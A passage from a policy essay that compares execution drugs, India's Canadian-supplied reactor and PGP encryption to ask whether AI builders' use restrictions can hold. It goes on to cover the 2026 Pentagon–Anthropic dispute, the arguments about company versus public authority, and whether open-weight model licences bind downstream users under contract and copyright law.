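The drug makers and their allies seem to have limited executions when the courts would not, though a determined state can usually still find a way to carry them out. Eric Berger, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, observes that executions stopped in numerous states, often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court let states do more or less what they wanted. But the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) projected 47 executions for that year, up from 25 in 2024. Florida accounted for 19 of the 47.

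A state may have to pay a lot for an execution drug. In October 2026 Indiana paid $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital. Lawyers for Jeffrey Weisheit, whom the state executed the following week, said a hospital would have paid $9,000 for them, according to Rahman (2026), in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*. Indiana law keeps the supplier secret, but the lawyers say they used an improperly redacted invoice to identify it as a pharmacy at risk of losing its licence over safety violations.

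The companies' refusal may also have made some executions worse. States experimented with new drugs, including midazolam, and Konrad reports that witnesses saw problems such as gasping or convulsions in seven of the eleven midazolam executions of 2017. Lain thinks that lethal injection was always painful and that people didn't know. Even if Lain is right, the companies could only keep their own products out of most executions, and had no say over what the states used instead.

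### The Canadian reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor as foreign aid. India promised to use the reactor, and anything it produced, only for peaceful purposes. Canada got no right to send inspectors.

A reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium in its fuel, and a country with the right chemical plant can extract it. India built such a plant itself. In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would not accept the use of its technology in a nuclear explosion. Gandhi declined to discuss a hypothetical case.

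On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That description was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and the 1956 agreement did not say whether a peaceful purpose could include an explosion. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the contract had a gap, and India could decide how to fill it because it had the reactor.

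Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it two years later. It could not take the reactor back, and India kept running it until 2010.

The longer-term penalty was more serious. Countries that exported nuclear technology set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules, and India lost most foreign nuclear trade until the group made an exception for it in 2008. People who think conditions can last therefore treat India's 1974 nuclear test as a lesson in how to write them. Later supply agreements relied much more on inspections and on suppliers all asking for the same terms.

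The record since then gives them some support. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Export conditions don't fully explain this, because treaties and alliances also mattered. Vermeer also thinks that Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, even though it produced much of the system that now restrains that spread.

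### PGP and encryption

Vermeer's comparison of four technologies suggests that physical things are much easier to govern than non-physical ones. The encryption program PGP is a good illustration. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a government licence to export it.

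Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away his encryption program PGP in June 1991, including the source code. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken the export law, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By that time MIT Press had published the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. In 2000 the US government lifted most of its controls on encryption software of this kind.

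PGP differs from the other cases because the government imposed the restriction, while the builder wanted the program to spread. This makes it stronger evidence that published code is hard to control, since the US government had criminal law, investigators and far more money than any software company, and still could not stop people from copying the program.

The export controls did work on companies. Netscape, whose browser was the most popular of the mid-1990s, offered customers abroad a version with much weaker encryption. The government could prosecute its executives and damage its business. Patents had a similar effect. PGP used a patented method without the owner's permission, and individuals copied it anyway, but businesses that worried about the patent could buy a licensed version.

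### What makes conditions hold

Five factors explain most of the difference between these cases. The supply has to be scarce, or users will go elsewhere. The supplier has to know who its buyers are, and the buyers have to keep coming back, since the supplier can't threaten to cut off a customer who already has everything. Somebody has to be able to detect a breach, and the breach has to lead to a penalty, whether imposed by a court or through loss of business.

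| Case and restriction | Scarce supply | Identifiable buyers | Repeat purchases | Detectable breaches | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR licences: no gene drives, sterile seeds or human germline editing | In law, through patents; the materials are easy to get | Companies, but few academics | Companies need the licence for as long as they sell | Fairly easy once a product is on sale | Loss of the licence; a patent lawsuit | Companies accepted the terms; a scientist in China edited embryos anyway |
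| Execution drugs: no sale to execution chambers | Approved products only; pharmacies can mix their own | Yes, until states hid behind intermediaries | Yes, because the drugs expire | Harder since the secrecy laws | Distributors risk losing supply; courts disagreed | States paid more, hid their suppliers or changed method |
| Canadian reactor: peaceful use only | Yes, at first | Yes, one government | Few | Only after the explosion | End of cooperation; later, loss of most nuclear trade | India tested a device and kept the reactor |
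| PGP: no export without a licence | No | No | No | Rarely | Prosecution, mainly a threat to companies | The program spread worldwide; large companies obeyed |

The factors are not equally important. India's breach was very easy to detect, but detection didn't help Canada because India already had the plutonium. Repeat purchases probably matter more than contract wording. Lundbeck's controls began to affect the states when their stocks ran down, whereas Canada supplied a reactor that could run for fifty years.

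Penalties also work best on intermediaries. A state prison system has little to fear from Pfizer, but a drug wholesaler that loses Pfizer's products loses hospital customers. Netscape and the seed companies also had legitimate businesses that were worth far more to them than the forbidden use.

Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and the table leaves out how much the user wants the forbidden use. Monsanto could do without gene drives, but India's leaders cared a great deal about having a nuclear option, and stricter terms from Canada might only have delayed them.

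### What the comparison predicts for AI

Hosted AI has most of the features that helped the drug makers, and some of them are stronger. A customer depends on the host for every request and can't stockpile future answers, although distillation comes close. The builder can also close an account without asking a court, unlike McKesson, which was trying to recover something it had already delivered. The builder can usually identify business customers by their names and bank accounts, though they may resell access or lie about what they are doing.

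This view is weakest where it relies on scarcity, because competitors sell similar models. The host may also fail to detect breaches, because customers with sensitive work will ask it not to monitor their use, and a government can make secrecy a condition of the contract.

Open-weight AI looks much more like PGP. Once the files are public, the supply is unlimited, most users are anonymous, nobody needs to return to the builder for another copy, and breaches of the terms are hard to notice. Many AI licences restrict use, and the builder can still threaten to sue. Judging by past cases, companies with lawyers and reputations will mostly obey those terms, but criminals and foreign armies will not.

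A model on a customer's own servers, as in the example of the ministry and its loyalty scores, resembles the Canadian reactor because the builder knows the buyer and has a signed promise but can't take the model back. The builder can still withhold updates, repairs and the next model. This leverage should be strongest when new models quickly make old ones obsolete.

If the comparison is right, restrictions on hosted models should work well against ordinary businesses and less well against governments, which can pay thirty times the normal price or change the law. They should be better at keeping one builder's model out of a use than at preventing the use, because the customer may switch to another supplier, possibly a less careful one. A refusal should also be far more effective if all the leading builders make it. States could switch from one company's drug to another's until nearly every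 manufacturer refused to supply them, and Canada had much less influence alone than the supplier countries had together.

Refusal will probably be harder for AI companies than it was for the drug makers. Lundbeck and Pfizer gave up very little revenue and protected valuable brands. An AI company that refuses a defence ministry may lose one of its largest customers to a competitor, a loss its investors will notice. Conditions that cost the builder this much are less likely to last than the ones on Nembutal, even when the builder has the technology to enforce them.

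## The view that builders should not have the last word

Some people think no company should have the power to hold a defence ministry to its conditions, a kind of control Szilard never gained over the atomic bomb. Officials who hold this view argue that elected governments, unlike private firms, answer for the use of force. Free-software activists think people should decide for themselves what they do with a program.

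### Elected governments and the use of force

Officials argued most openly for public authority in early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company's terms prohibited using Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain federal systems on security grounds.

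In February 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters why he objected to Anthropic limiting military use of its AI (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He argued that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply, and that a company bypasses this process when it adds its own rules for the military. "That is not democratic," he said. Michael did want safeguards, but ones suited to military work. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Fox News (2026) reported.

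Michael also made a practical complaint in Pirate Wires. He said that Anthropic wanted to judge any case its terms didn't cover, and that he could not list in advance every exception a department of three million people might need. On that account, Anthropic was asking to keep what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, pointed out that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. As Rob Wiblin (2026) recounts Luckey's argument, which Wiblin rejects, putting the ban in a supplier's contract gives the supplier a say in those decisions.

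Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, shares the Trump administration's view. She wrote in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that Anthropic "overreached". If the company thought the law was inadequate, she argued, it should have told Congress what AI could do and pressed for a better one.

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. He asks people who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029, whose supplier xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Rozenshtein thinks this president should be free to drop xAI. But a right to change suppliers is much less than Michael was asking for, since it doesn't require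 the supplier to comply.

Michael's argument also overstates Congress's involvement. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the demand for "any lawful use" came from a memo Hegseth issued in January 2026. Hegseth, unlike Anthropic's managers, answers to an elected president, but Congress had not voted for either side's terms.

Gilad Abiri, another law professor, extends the objection beyond the military. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) praises its openness but denies that publishing rules makes a company accountable to the people who live under them. In 2023 Anthropic had helped ask about a thousand Americans what principles an AI should follow. Their list overlapped with the company's by only about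 half, and a model trained on it showed less bias and performed equally well. So public input is feasible and changes the rules. But this doesn't show that a panel of Americans has a better claim than Anthropic to decide for users in dozens of other countries.

### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The free-software movement rejected builders' conditions on use long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman argued in 2012 that users must be free to run a program for any purpose, which he calls freedom 0. He compares use restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. People will write terrible things with pens, including orders to torture someone, but he doesn't think this entitles pen makers to supervise them. The Open Source Definition has the same rule. Under it, a licence may not forbid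 use in business or genetic research, for example.

Stallman also thinks that restrictions would do little good and could wreck the free-software community. An operating system combines thousands of programs, so if each author banned a few uses, nobody could use the whole system without checking every program's restrictions.

Some AI developers now publish models under Responsible AI Licenses, which let anyone use the model for all but certain purposes. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, called these licences "nonfree and unethical" and argued that they also stop people from using a program for the common good, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. One writer on a mailing list of the GNU Project (2023), the movement's main software effort, objected to hosting as well, complaining that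 language models were either secret programs on somebody else's server or came with licences that restrict freedom 0.

This view reflects a fear that a few firms will decide what everyone else may do. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* warned in 2024 that the proprietary software companies that had already curtailed users' rights could dominate AI as well. Abiri similarly objects to a team in San Francisco choosing Claude's values for the world. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes Michael accusing Anthropic of trying to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

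These critics want to protect different users, though. Michael's argument covers only governments, so a company could accept it and still restrict all its other customers. Stallman's covers every user, including criminals and foreign armies, whom society would have to stop by some means other than a licence. His pen comparison is weaker for AI than for most software, because a pen adds almost nothing to what a torturer can do, whereas a capable model may supply skills that the user lacks.

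### What the law already allows

Defenders of Anthropic reply that "lawful" covers too much. Their best example is data that the government buys. Phone apps collect people's locations, and brokers compile and sell the data. A brief supporting Anthropic, attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), cites a January 2021 memo from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Another broker sold data to the military from apps that included a popular Muslim prayer app. No statute stops agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get.

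Until recently, the quantity of this data gave people some protection, because analysts needed weeks or months to go through it. AI can now match an anonymous trail of phone locations to a name, add the person's browsing records and social media posts, and do the same for everybody else in the database.

Neuberger agrees that using purchased data is legal and says that lawmaking inevitably lags behind technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks Congress should probably set the limits in the end. But he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*, that Congress "is not the fastest moving body in the world", and that for now the companies see the technology first. Michael answered that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

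The purchased data is good evidence of a gap in the law, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should fill that gap. Senator Ron Wyden has complained publicly about these purchases since at least 2022, so Congress has had time to ban them. It is hard to say whether Congress failed to keep up or chose to allow them. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to support unrestricted use. The poll undercuts the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, though the public still can't vote out Anthropic's managers.

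### Declining to take part

A seller may also not want to be involved. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, answers the political scientist Amy Zegart, who had objected that Anthropic was "elected by nobody". He points out that nobody elects potential recruits either, and that any of them may stay out of the army because they dislike what they might have to do. If too few people volunteer, the government can't fight the war, and Henderson considers that a useful check. Federal buying practice gives sellers some support, since the government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

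The comparison with recruits supports turning down a contract better than it supports keeping a say during one, since enlisted soldiers don't get to choose their missions. Anthropic answers that its Pentagon contracts had never included the two uses, which makes it more like a recruit who joined on stated terms.

How much power a refusal gives the seller depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. If a rival can do the same work, the refusal doesn't veto military policy, but it doesn't protect anyone from surveillance either. If no rival can, the refusal may protect people, but Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" becomes much more reasonable. Anthropic's defenders therefore can't easily claim both that its refusal made an important difference and that the Pentagon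 was free to buy from another company.

Refusing an *unlawful* order is easier to defend. A company that does so is enforcing the rules that Congress passed, so its refusal doesn't conflict with Michael's principle. Refusal may also be the only check that works in time, because, as Tillipman explains, a supplier under an ordinary federal contract who disputes what the government is doing must usually carry on and seek money afterwards, perhaps years later. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor.

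This defends only part of what Anthropic wanted, because the company's terms also covered some surveillance that is probably legal. Anthropic would also have to judge whether an order was lawful, often without knowing the facts. Its constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. An unlawful order could do the most damage in the military, but Abiri notes that Anthropic told *TIME* it would not necessarily train its military models on that constitution.

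### Safeguards as speech

Civil liberties groups also defend builders' limits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Five organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, make this argument in FIRE, EFF et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). People at Anthropic choose Claude's training data and train it to revise its answers against written principles, so its answers and refusals reflect their judgement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated online platforms' decisions about what to show as protected expression. The groups conclude that the government cannot make a company remove a model's safeguards, just as it cannot make a newspaper print an article. They call such an order compelled speech, which the Court rejected in 1943 when it ruled that schools could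 not force children to salute the flag.

The groups also claim retaliation. This claim would survive even if a court decided that a model's output isn't speech, because Amodei's public statements are speech and the government may not punish a company for them. When Hegseth announced the designation, he attacked Anthropic's "ideological whims" and promised to find a "more patriotic" service. A federal judge in California saw signs of retaliation in March 2026, though an appeals court later sided with the Pentagon.

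The argument about safeguards is weaker. In the groups' example, Claude picks targets and launches missiles without human help, which seems quite different from editing a newspaper. The groups also concede that the Pentagon can generally choose its contractors, so it would not normally have to keep buying Claude even if the argument succeeded.

A win for Anthropic might also make AI harder to regulate. Abiri wants the public to write AI's principles but, as quoted in the brief, accepts that a law requiring companies to train on them "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". If the Pentagon can't make Anthropic remove safeguards, Congress may struggle to make a more careless company add them. A law professor and former Federal Trade Commission official, writing in Fortune (2026), supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that technology companies have used the First Amendment for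 years to escape accountability. Courts would need some way to protect Anthropic's refusal to remove safeguards without also helping other companies escape accountability.

### Legislation instead of contracts

Tillipman, Rozenshtein and many others think neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set these rules. Tillipman calls the current system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only those who sign it. They can change it without public debate, and it may have important gaps.

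Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, which allowed any lawful use and set its limits by reference to existing law. After a public backlash, OpenAI added that nobody would "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman doubts that this rules out much, because the Pentagon is the first to interpret the laws, and information about Americans that turns up during some other task may not count as intentional surveillance.

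Rozenshtein argues that only legislation can survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what sellers must build into them and what the military and sellers must report. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) recommends restricting what the military may do and strengthening government procurement law to protect suppliers.

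David Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, goes further, arguing that private limits can do harm even when they are good. He agrees with both of Anthropic's limits. But he says that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted them, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and a later chief executive could have dropped them just as quietly. He takes as his model the 1978 surveillance law, which Congress passed after a Senate committee exposed CIA and FBI spying on Americans.

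Buying rules can still be useful. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that a government can shape a system's design through its purchase requirements, whereas a legal review of a finished weapon comes late. This helps only if the government wants restraint, and Hegseth's memo used purchasing to remove limits.

One objection is that Congress may not act. Its contribution by 27 February seems to have been a letter from four senators urging the two sides to keep talking, according to CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Statutes also have gaps. The ACLU and CDT describe weak enforcement of existing privacy protections and agencies that look for loopholes in the law, so a new law would need courts or inspectors who could find out what the military was doing.

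Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military has limited ability to inspect or control the AI systems that inform its decisions, because it mostly rents them. A ban on certain uses would not change this. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, but the data company Palantir owns it. The Pentagon got looser terms by changing suppliers, they say, but it still depends on suppliers. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI, beginning with the data systems, while still buying some commercial technology.

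### Disagreements about values and about facts

No evidence will show whether a company should carry out a lawful order it thinks is wrong, how much harm is worth tolerating for the sake of users' freedom, or how to interpret Congress's silence. People who read that silence as permission will see Anthropic's terms as an attempt to add to the law, while others will see them as a seller's caution.

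Whether refusing changes what a government does is a factual question. One argument, made in Small Wars Journal, is that a government's requirements "migrate" to another supplier when one declines, and OpenAI's quick deal fits that. But a new supplier can sign a contract without replacing the old system. In October 2026 Toh and Mullins reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude, and that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

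Gantt's claim that private limits weaken the demand for legislation can also be tested, though this dispute is a poor test because the Pentagon rejected the limits in public. Execution drugs offer a little evidence against his claim, because state legislatures still passed laws after manufacturers refused to supply prisons. However, these were secrecy laws that made the refusals easier to get round.

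Stallman's prediction that use restrictions achieve little fits PGP better than it fits Netscape or the seed companies.

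## Whether licence terms bind people the builder never meets

Most people who run an open-weight model never deal with its builder, and many download a copy that someone else has changed and republished. Whether the builder's licence binds them depends mainly on contract and copyright law. Courts have hardly begun to consider model weights, so the most useful American cases concern model trains, a video game, printer cartridges and soybeans.

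### What the licences forbid

The licences with use restrictions that the Free Software Foundation objected to are called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argued for them. Companies and governments had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce, and the paper proposed turning them into licence terms. A developer could then sue a violator for breach of contract, intellectual property infringement, or both. Some of the sample terms are very specific. One, for a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, forbids using the model to forecast the weather anywhere else.

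The restrictions in these licences are meant to apply to later users too. Under the licences from BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, anyone who passes on the model or a version derived from it must put the same restrictions in their own licence and tell the next user about them.

Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models. The 2023 policy for Llama 2 banned, among other things, harassment, unlicensed medical or legal practice and military use. Anyone who redistributed the model had to include a copy of the licence. In September 2024 the policy for Llama 3.2 also forbade removing the model's safety measures. Llama 4's policy, from April 2025, kept the military ban.

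Google's 2024 terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, similarly required people who passed on Gemma or a derived model to supply a copy of the agreement. The terms also prohibited some uses, including making pornography, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes. Google dropped these restrictions for Gemma 4, which it released in April 2026 under the Apache licence, a standard open source licence that allows any use.

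### Who has agreed to the contract

A contract binds the people who accept it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that a page merely links to. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages, so anyone who downloads it there has probably made a contract with Meta.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley doubt that licence terms give builders much control over people they never meet. "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't," they write, meaning that a contract binds only those who agree to it. They point out that people regularly upload copies of models with the licence changed or missing, and that one website let visitors use Stable Diffusion,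 a popular image generator, without showing them any terms. Someone who gets a model this way has not agreed to the builder's terms.

Even people who did click may have a defence, because American contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state rules that do the same job as copyright. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a telephone database, although copyright didn't cover the listings. In 2022 the appeals court in New York refused to let Genius, a lyrics website, use its terms to stop Google copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. In 2024 a federal judge in California threw out claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts from its site. He thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

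Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce terms that stop customers from building competing models. Bans on harmful uses should be easier to enforce, because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects something other than control over copying. But they think even these bans could be unenforceable if other courts follow the California judge.

A builder who wins a claim for breach of licence may recover little, because contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a company that gave its model away will struggle to show one. Other laws don't help much either. The main federal hacking statute covers people who get into a computer, or part of one, that is closed to them. Henderson and Lemley think it a stretch to apply the statute to someone who strips the safeguards from a model on their own machine. Trade secret law offers little protection for something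 the builder has published.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright can bind people who have not agreed to a licence. If it protects a model's weights, nobody may copy them without the builder's permission, and the builder can attach terms to that permission. Without copyright in the weights, the builder has very little to license.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone who instructs a commissioned artist. Training a model looks similar, since people choose the data and the method but an automated process sets each weight. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

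Compiled software is a difficulty for this argument because it is also a long string of numbers that almost nobody can read, yet copyright has protected it since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the code from which a compiler produced those numbers, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This seems right, but a judge might still hesitate to say that a company that spent heavily on a model owns nothing in it. The civil liberties groups that backed Anthropic also argued that Claude's answers express its makers' judgement, which sounds like authorship. Henderson and Lemley note, however, that the law may require different amounts of human control for free speech and for copyright.

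Builders could fall back on claiming copyright in their selection of training data, but taking everything available on the internet is not a very creative selection. Copyright probably protects the small program that runs the weights, but users can easily replace it with another. The European Union, unlike the United States, gives a separate right to people who invest heavily in assembling a database. It is doubtful that weights would qualify, because that right was designed for collecting existing data, not creating new data.

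*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) deals with other people's copyright in the training data. Models sometimes memorise passages from that data. If a memorised passage counts as a copy, downloading the weights makes another copy, which may infringe the copyright. Two European courts disagreed about whether models contain such copies within a week in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, while a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics.

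That right would belong to the songwriter, though, not the builder. A builder could in theory make a model memorise some of the company's own writing and then claim copyright in that. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try, because authors who are suing AI companies rely on the same argument.

### Conditions and covenants

Even if a court decides that copyright protects weights, breaking a licence term isn't always infringement. American courts distinguish a condition, on which the permission to copy depends, from a covenant, which is only a promise. A copyright owner can sue for infringement if someone copies a work without meeting a condition. If someone breaks a covenant, the owner has only a contract claim, which can't be used against a person who never agreed to the licence.

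Robert Jacobsen published free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and left out the credits that the licence required. The licence let people copy and change the files "provided that" they met certain terms, and in 2008 a federal appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that these terms were conditions. Jacobsen could therefore sue for infringement even though he had given the software away.

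*MDY v. Blizzard*, decided two years later, reached the opposite result. MDY sold a program that played the video game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned such programs in its terms. It argued that players who used one lost their permission to run the game, so they infringed its copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory. The appeals court held that the ban was a covenant. Copyright gives an owner control over acts such as copying, adapting and distributing a work, and cheating at a game is none of these. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn anything it disliked into copyright infringement by banning it in the licence.

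In an AI licence, a duty to pass on the terms resembles the train licence's terms, because it governs how people distribute copies. A ban on mass surveillance looks more like the ban on cheating, because it governs what people do with a copy they already have. Writing "provided that" in front of the ban may not make it a condition, at least in the western states where *MDY* is binding.

Contract law has nearly the opposite effect. The more closely a term resembles control over copying, the more likely a court is to hold that copyright law overrides it. So if weights have no copyright, a court is more likely to enforce the ban on surveillance than the duty to pass that ban on. But the ban then binds only people who accepted it.

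### Cartridges and soybeans

In patent law, it matters whether people copy a product or merely resell it. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse or resell them. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them again. Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for patent infringement and lost in the Supreme Court in 2017. The Court held that when a patent owner sells an item, its patent rights in that item end, whatever the buyer has promised. Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breaking their promise, but not companies that bought the cartridges from them.

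Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, which normally sells them for uses such as animal feed, and planted them. Many had Monsanto's patented resistance to a weedkiller, so he sprayed the field and saved seed from the surviving plants for later years. He had signed nothing that covered those beans, but in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto in *Bowman v. Monsanto*. The Court held that the company's patent rights had run out in the beans he bought, but not in the new ones he grew from them.

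Passing on a model's weights is more like growing new soybeans from Monsanto's patented seed than reselling a used printer cartridge, because it makes a new copy. Any rights the builder had in the weights would therefore not run out as the model spread. But Monsanto had a patent, and a builder may have no comparable right.

### A model that changes hands twice

Suppose company A publishes a model under a licence that forbids mass surveillance and requires anyone who republishes the model to pass on the ban. B clicks to accept the licence, fine-tunes the model to analyse camera footage and republishes it under a licence with no restrictions. C, a security firm, downloads B's version and uses it to track protesters.

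A has a fairly good claim against B, who accepted the contract and then broke the duty to pass on the ban. If copyright protects the weights, B has probably infringed it too under the reasoning in *Jacobsen*, because B's version contains most of A's model. A could then ask a court to order B to stop distributing that version, and send takedown notices to websites that host copies. Without copyright, A has only the contract. B will argue that copyright law overrides the contract, and A will have trouble proving a loss.

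Although C is the one tracking protesters, A has a weaker claim against C because they have no contract. If copyright protects the weights, A can argue that C copied them without permission, since B had no right to offer them on those terms. C's not knowing this is no defence to infringement, though it may reduce the damages. C could reply that A's licence gives permission to everyone who receives the model, but it is hard to see how C could rely on the licence while ignoring its restrictions. C has a better argument under *MDY*, which might require A to show that C did something wrong in copying the model, not just in using it.

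If copyright doesn't protect the weights, A can do nothing about C. Only a law against the surveillance itself would help, and somebody other than A would probably have to enforce it.

A's position would be even weaker if C never downloaded the model and just sent footage to B's website. C would then copy no weights, so A would have no obvious copyright claim against C even if the weights were protected. A would also be in a weaker position if C distilled a new model from the answers A's model gives. Most builders disclaim ownership of their models' answers, and anyone who found a collection of those answers online would have made no promise about how to use them.

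### How often restrictions disappear

Some models have changed hands at least twice. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that 7 per cent of downloads were of models that had been adapted at least twice.

Most of the popular models on Hugging Face have no use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site on 11 January 2026 and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, mostly Apache or MIT, and only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy.

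The 21.2 per cent excludes Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up nearly a fifth of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the models' description pages mention it. Even if they did, the policy might not bind anyone. Chae and colleagues think the Apache licence leaves no room for a separate list of banned uses, because it grants broad rights, doesn't require users to accept anything and sets out all the conditions for passing the work on.

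In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at all 1.7 million models then on the site. Only about 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions, including Llama's and Gemma's, accounted for 12.1 per cent and open source licences for 61.5 per cent. These must be shares of the licensed models, since fewer than two in five models had a licence. The open source figure almost matches the later one from Chae and colleagues, but this is a coincidence because they counted only popular models.

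Restrictive licences look more important when models are weighted by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences allowing any use were covering a shrinking share of downloads, mainly because licences with acceptable use policies were gaining share. This finding predates Google's change to the Gemma licence.

Restrictions also tend to disappear when people adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers about two million models, found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive. Some developers took a model whose licence banned commercial use and put their own version under the MIT licence, which allows people to sell it.

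*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) traced the licences of parent and child models in a set of 317,133 language models. More than half the models lacked a licence label or a record of how they were made, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the missing information. They judged 36.8 per cent of the licence patterns incompatible. Of the problems they found, 19.3 per cent involved replacing a licence that restricts how people use AI with an ordinary one. Because these figures count patterns rather than individual models, they don't show what share of models breaks its parent's terms.

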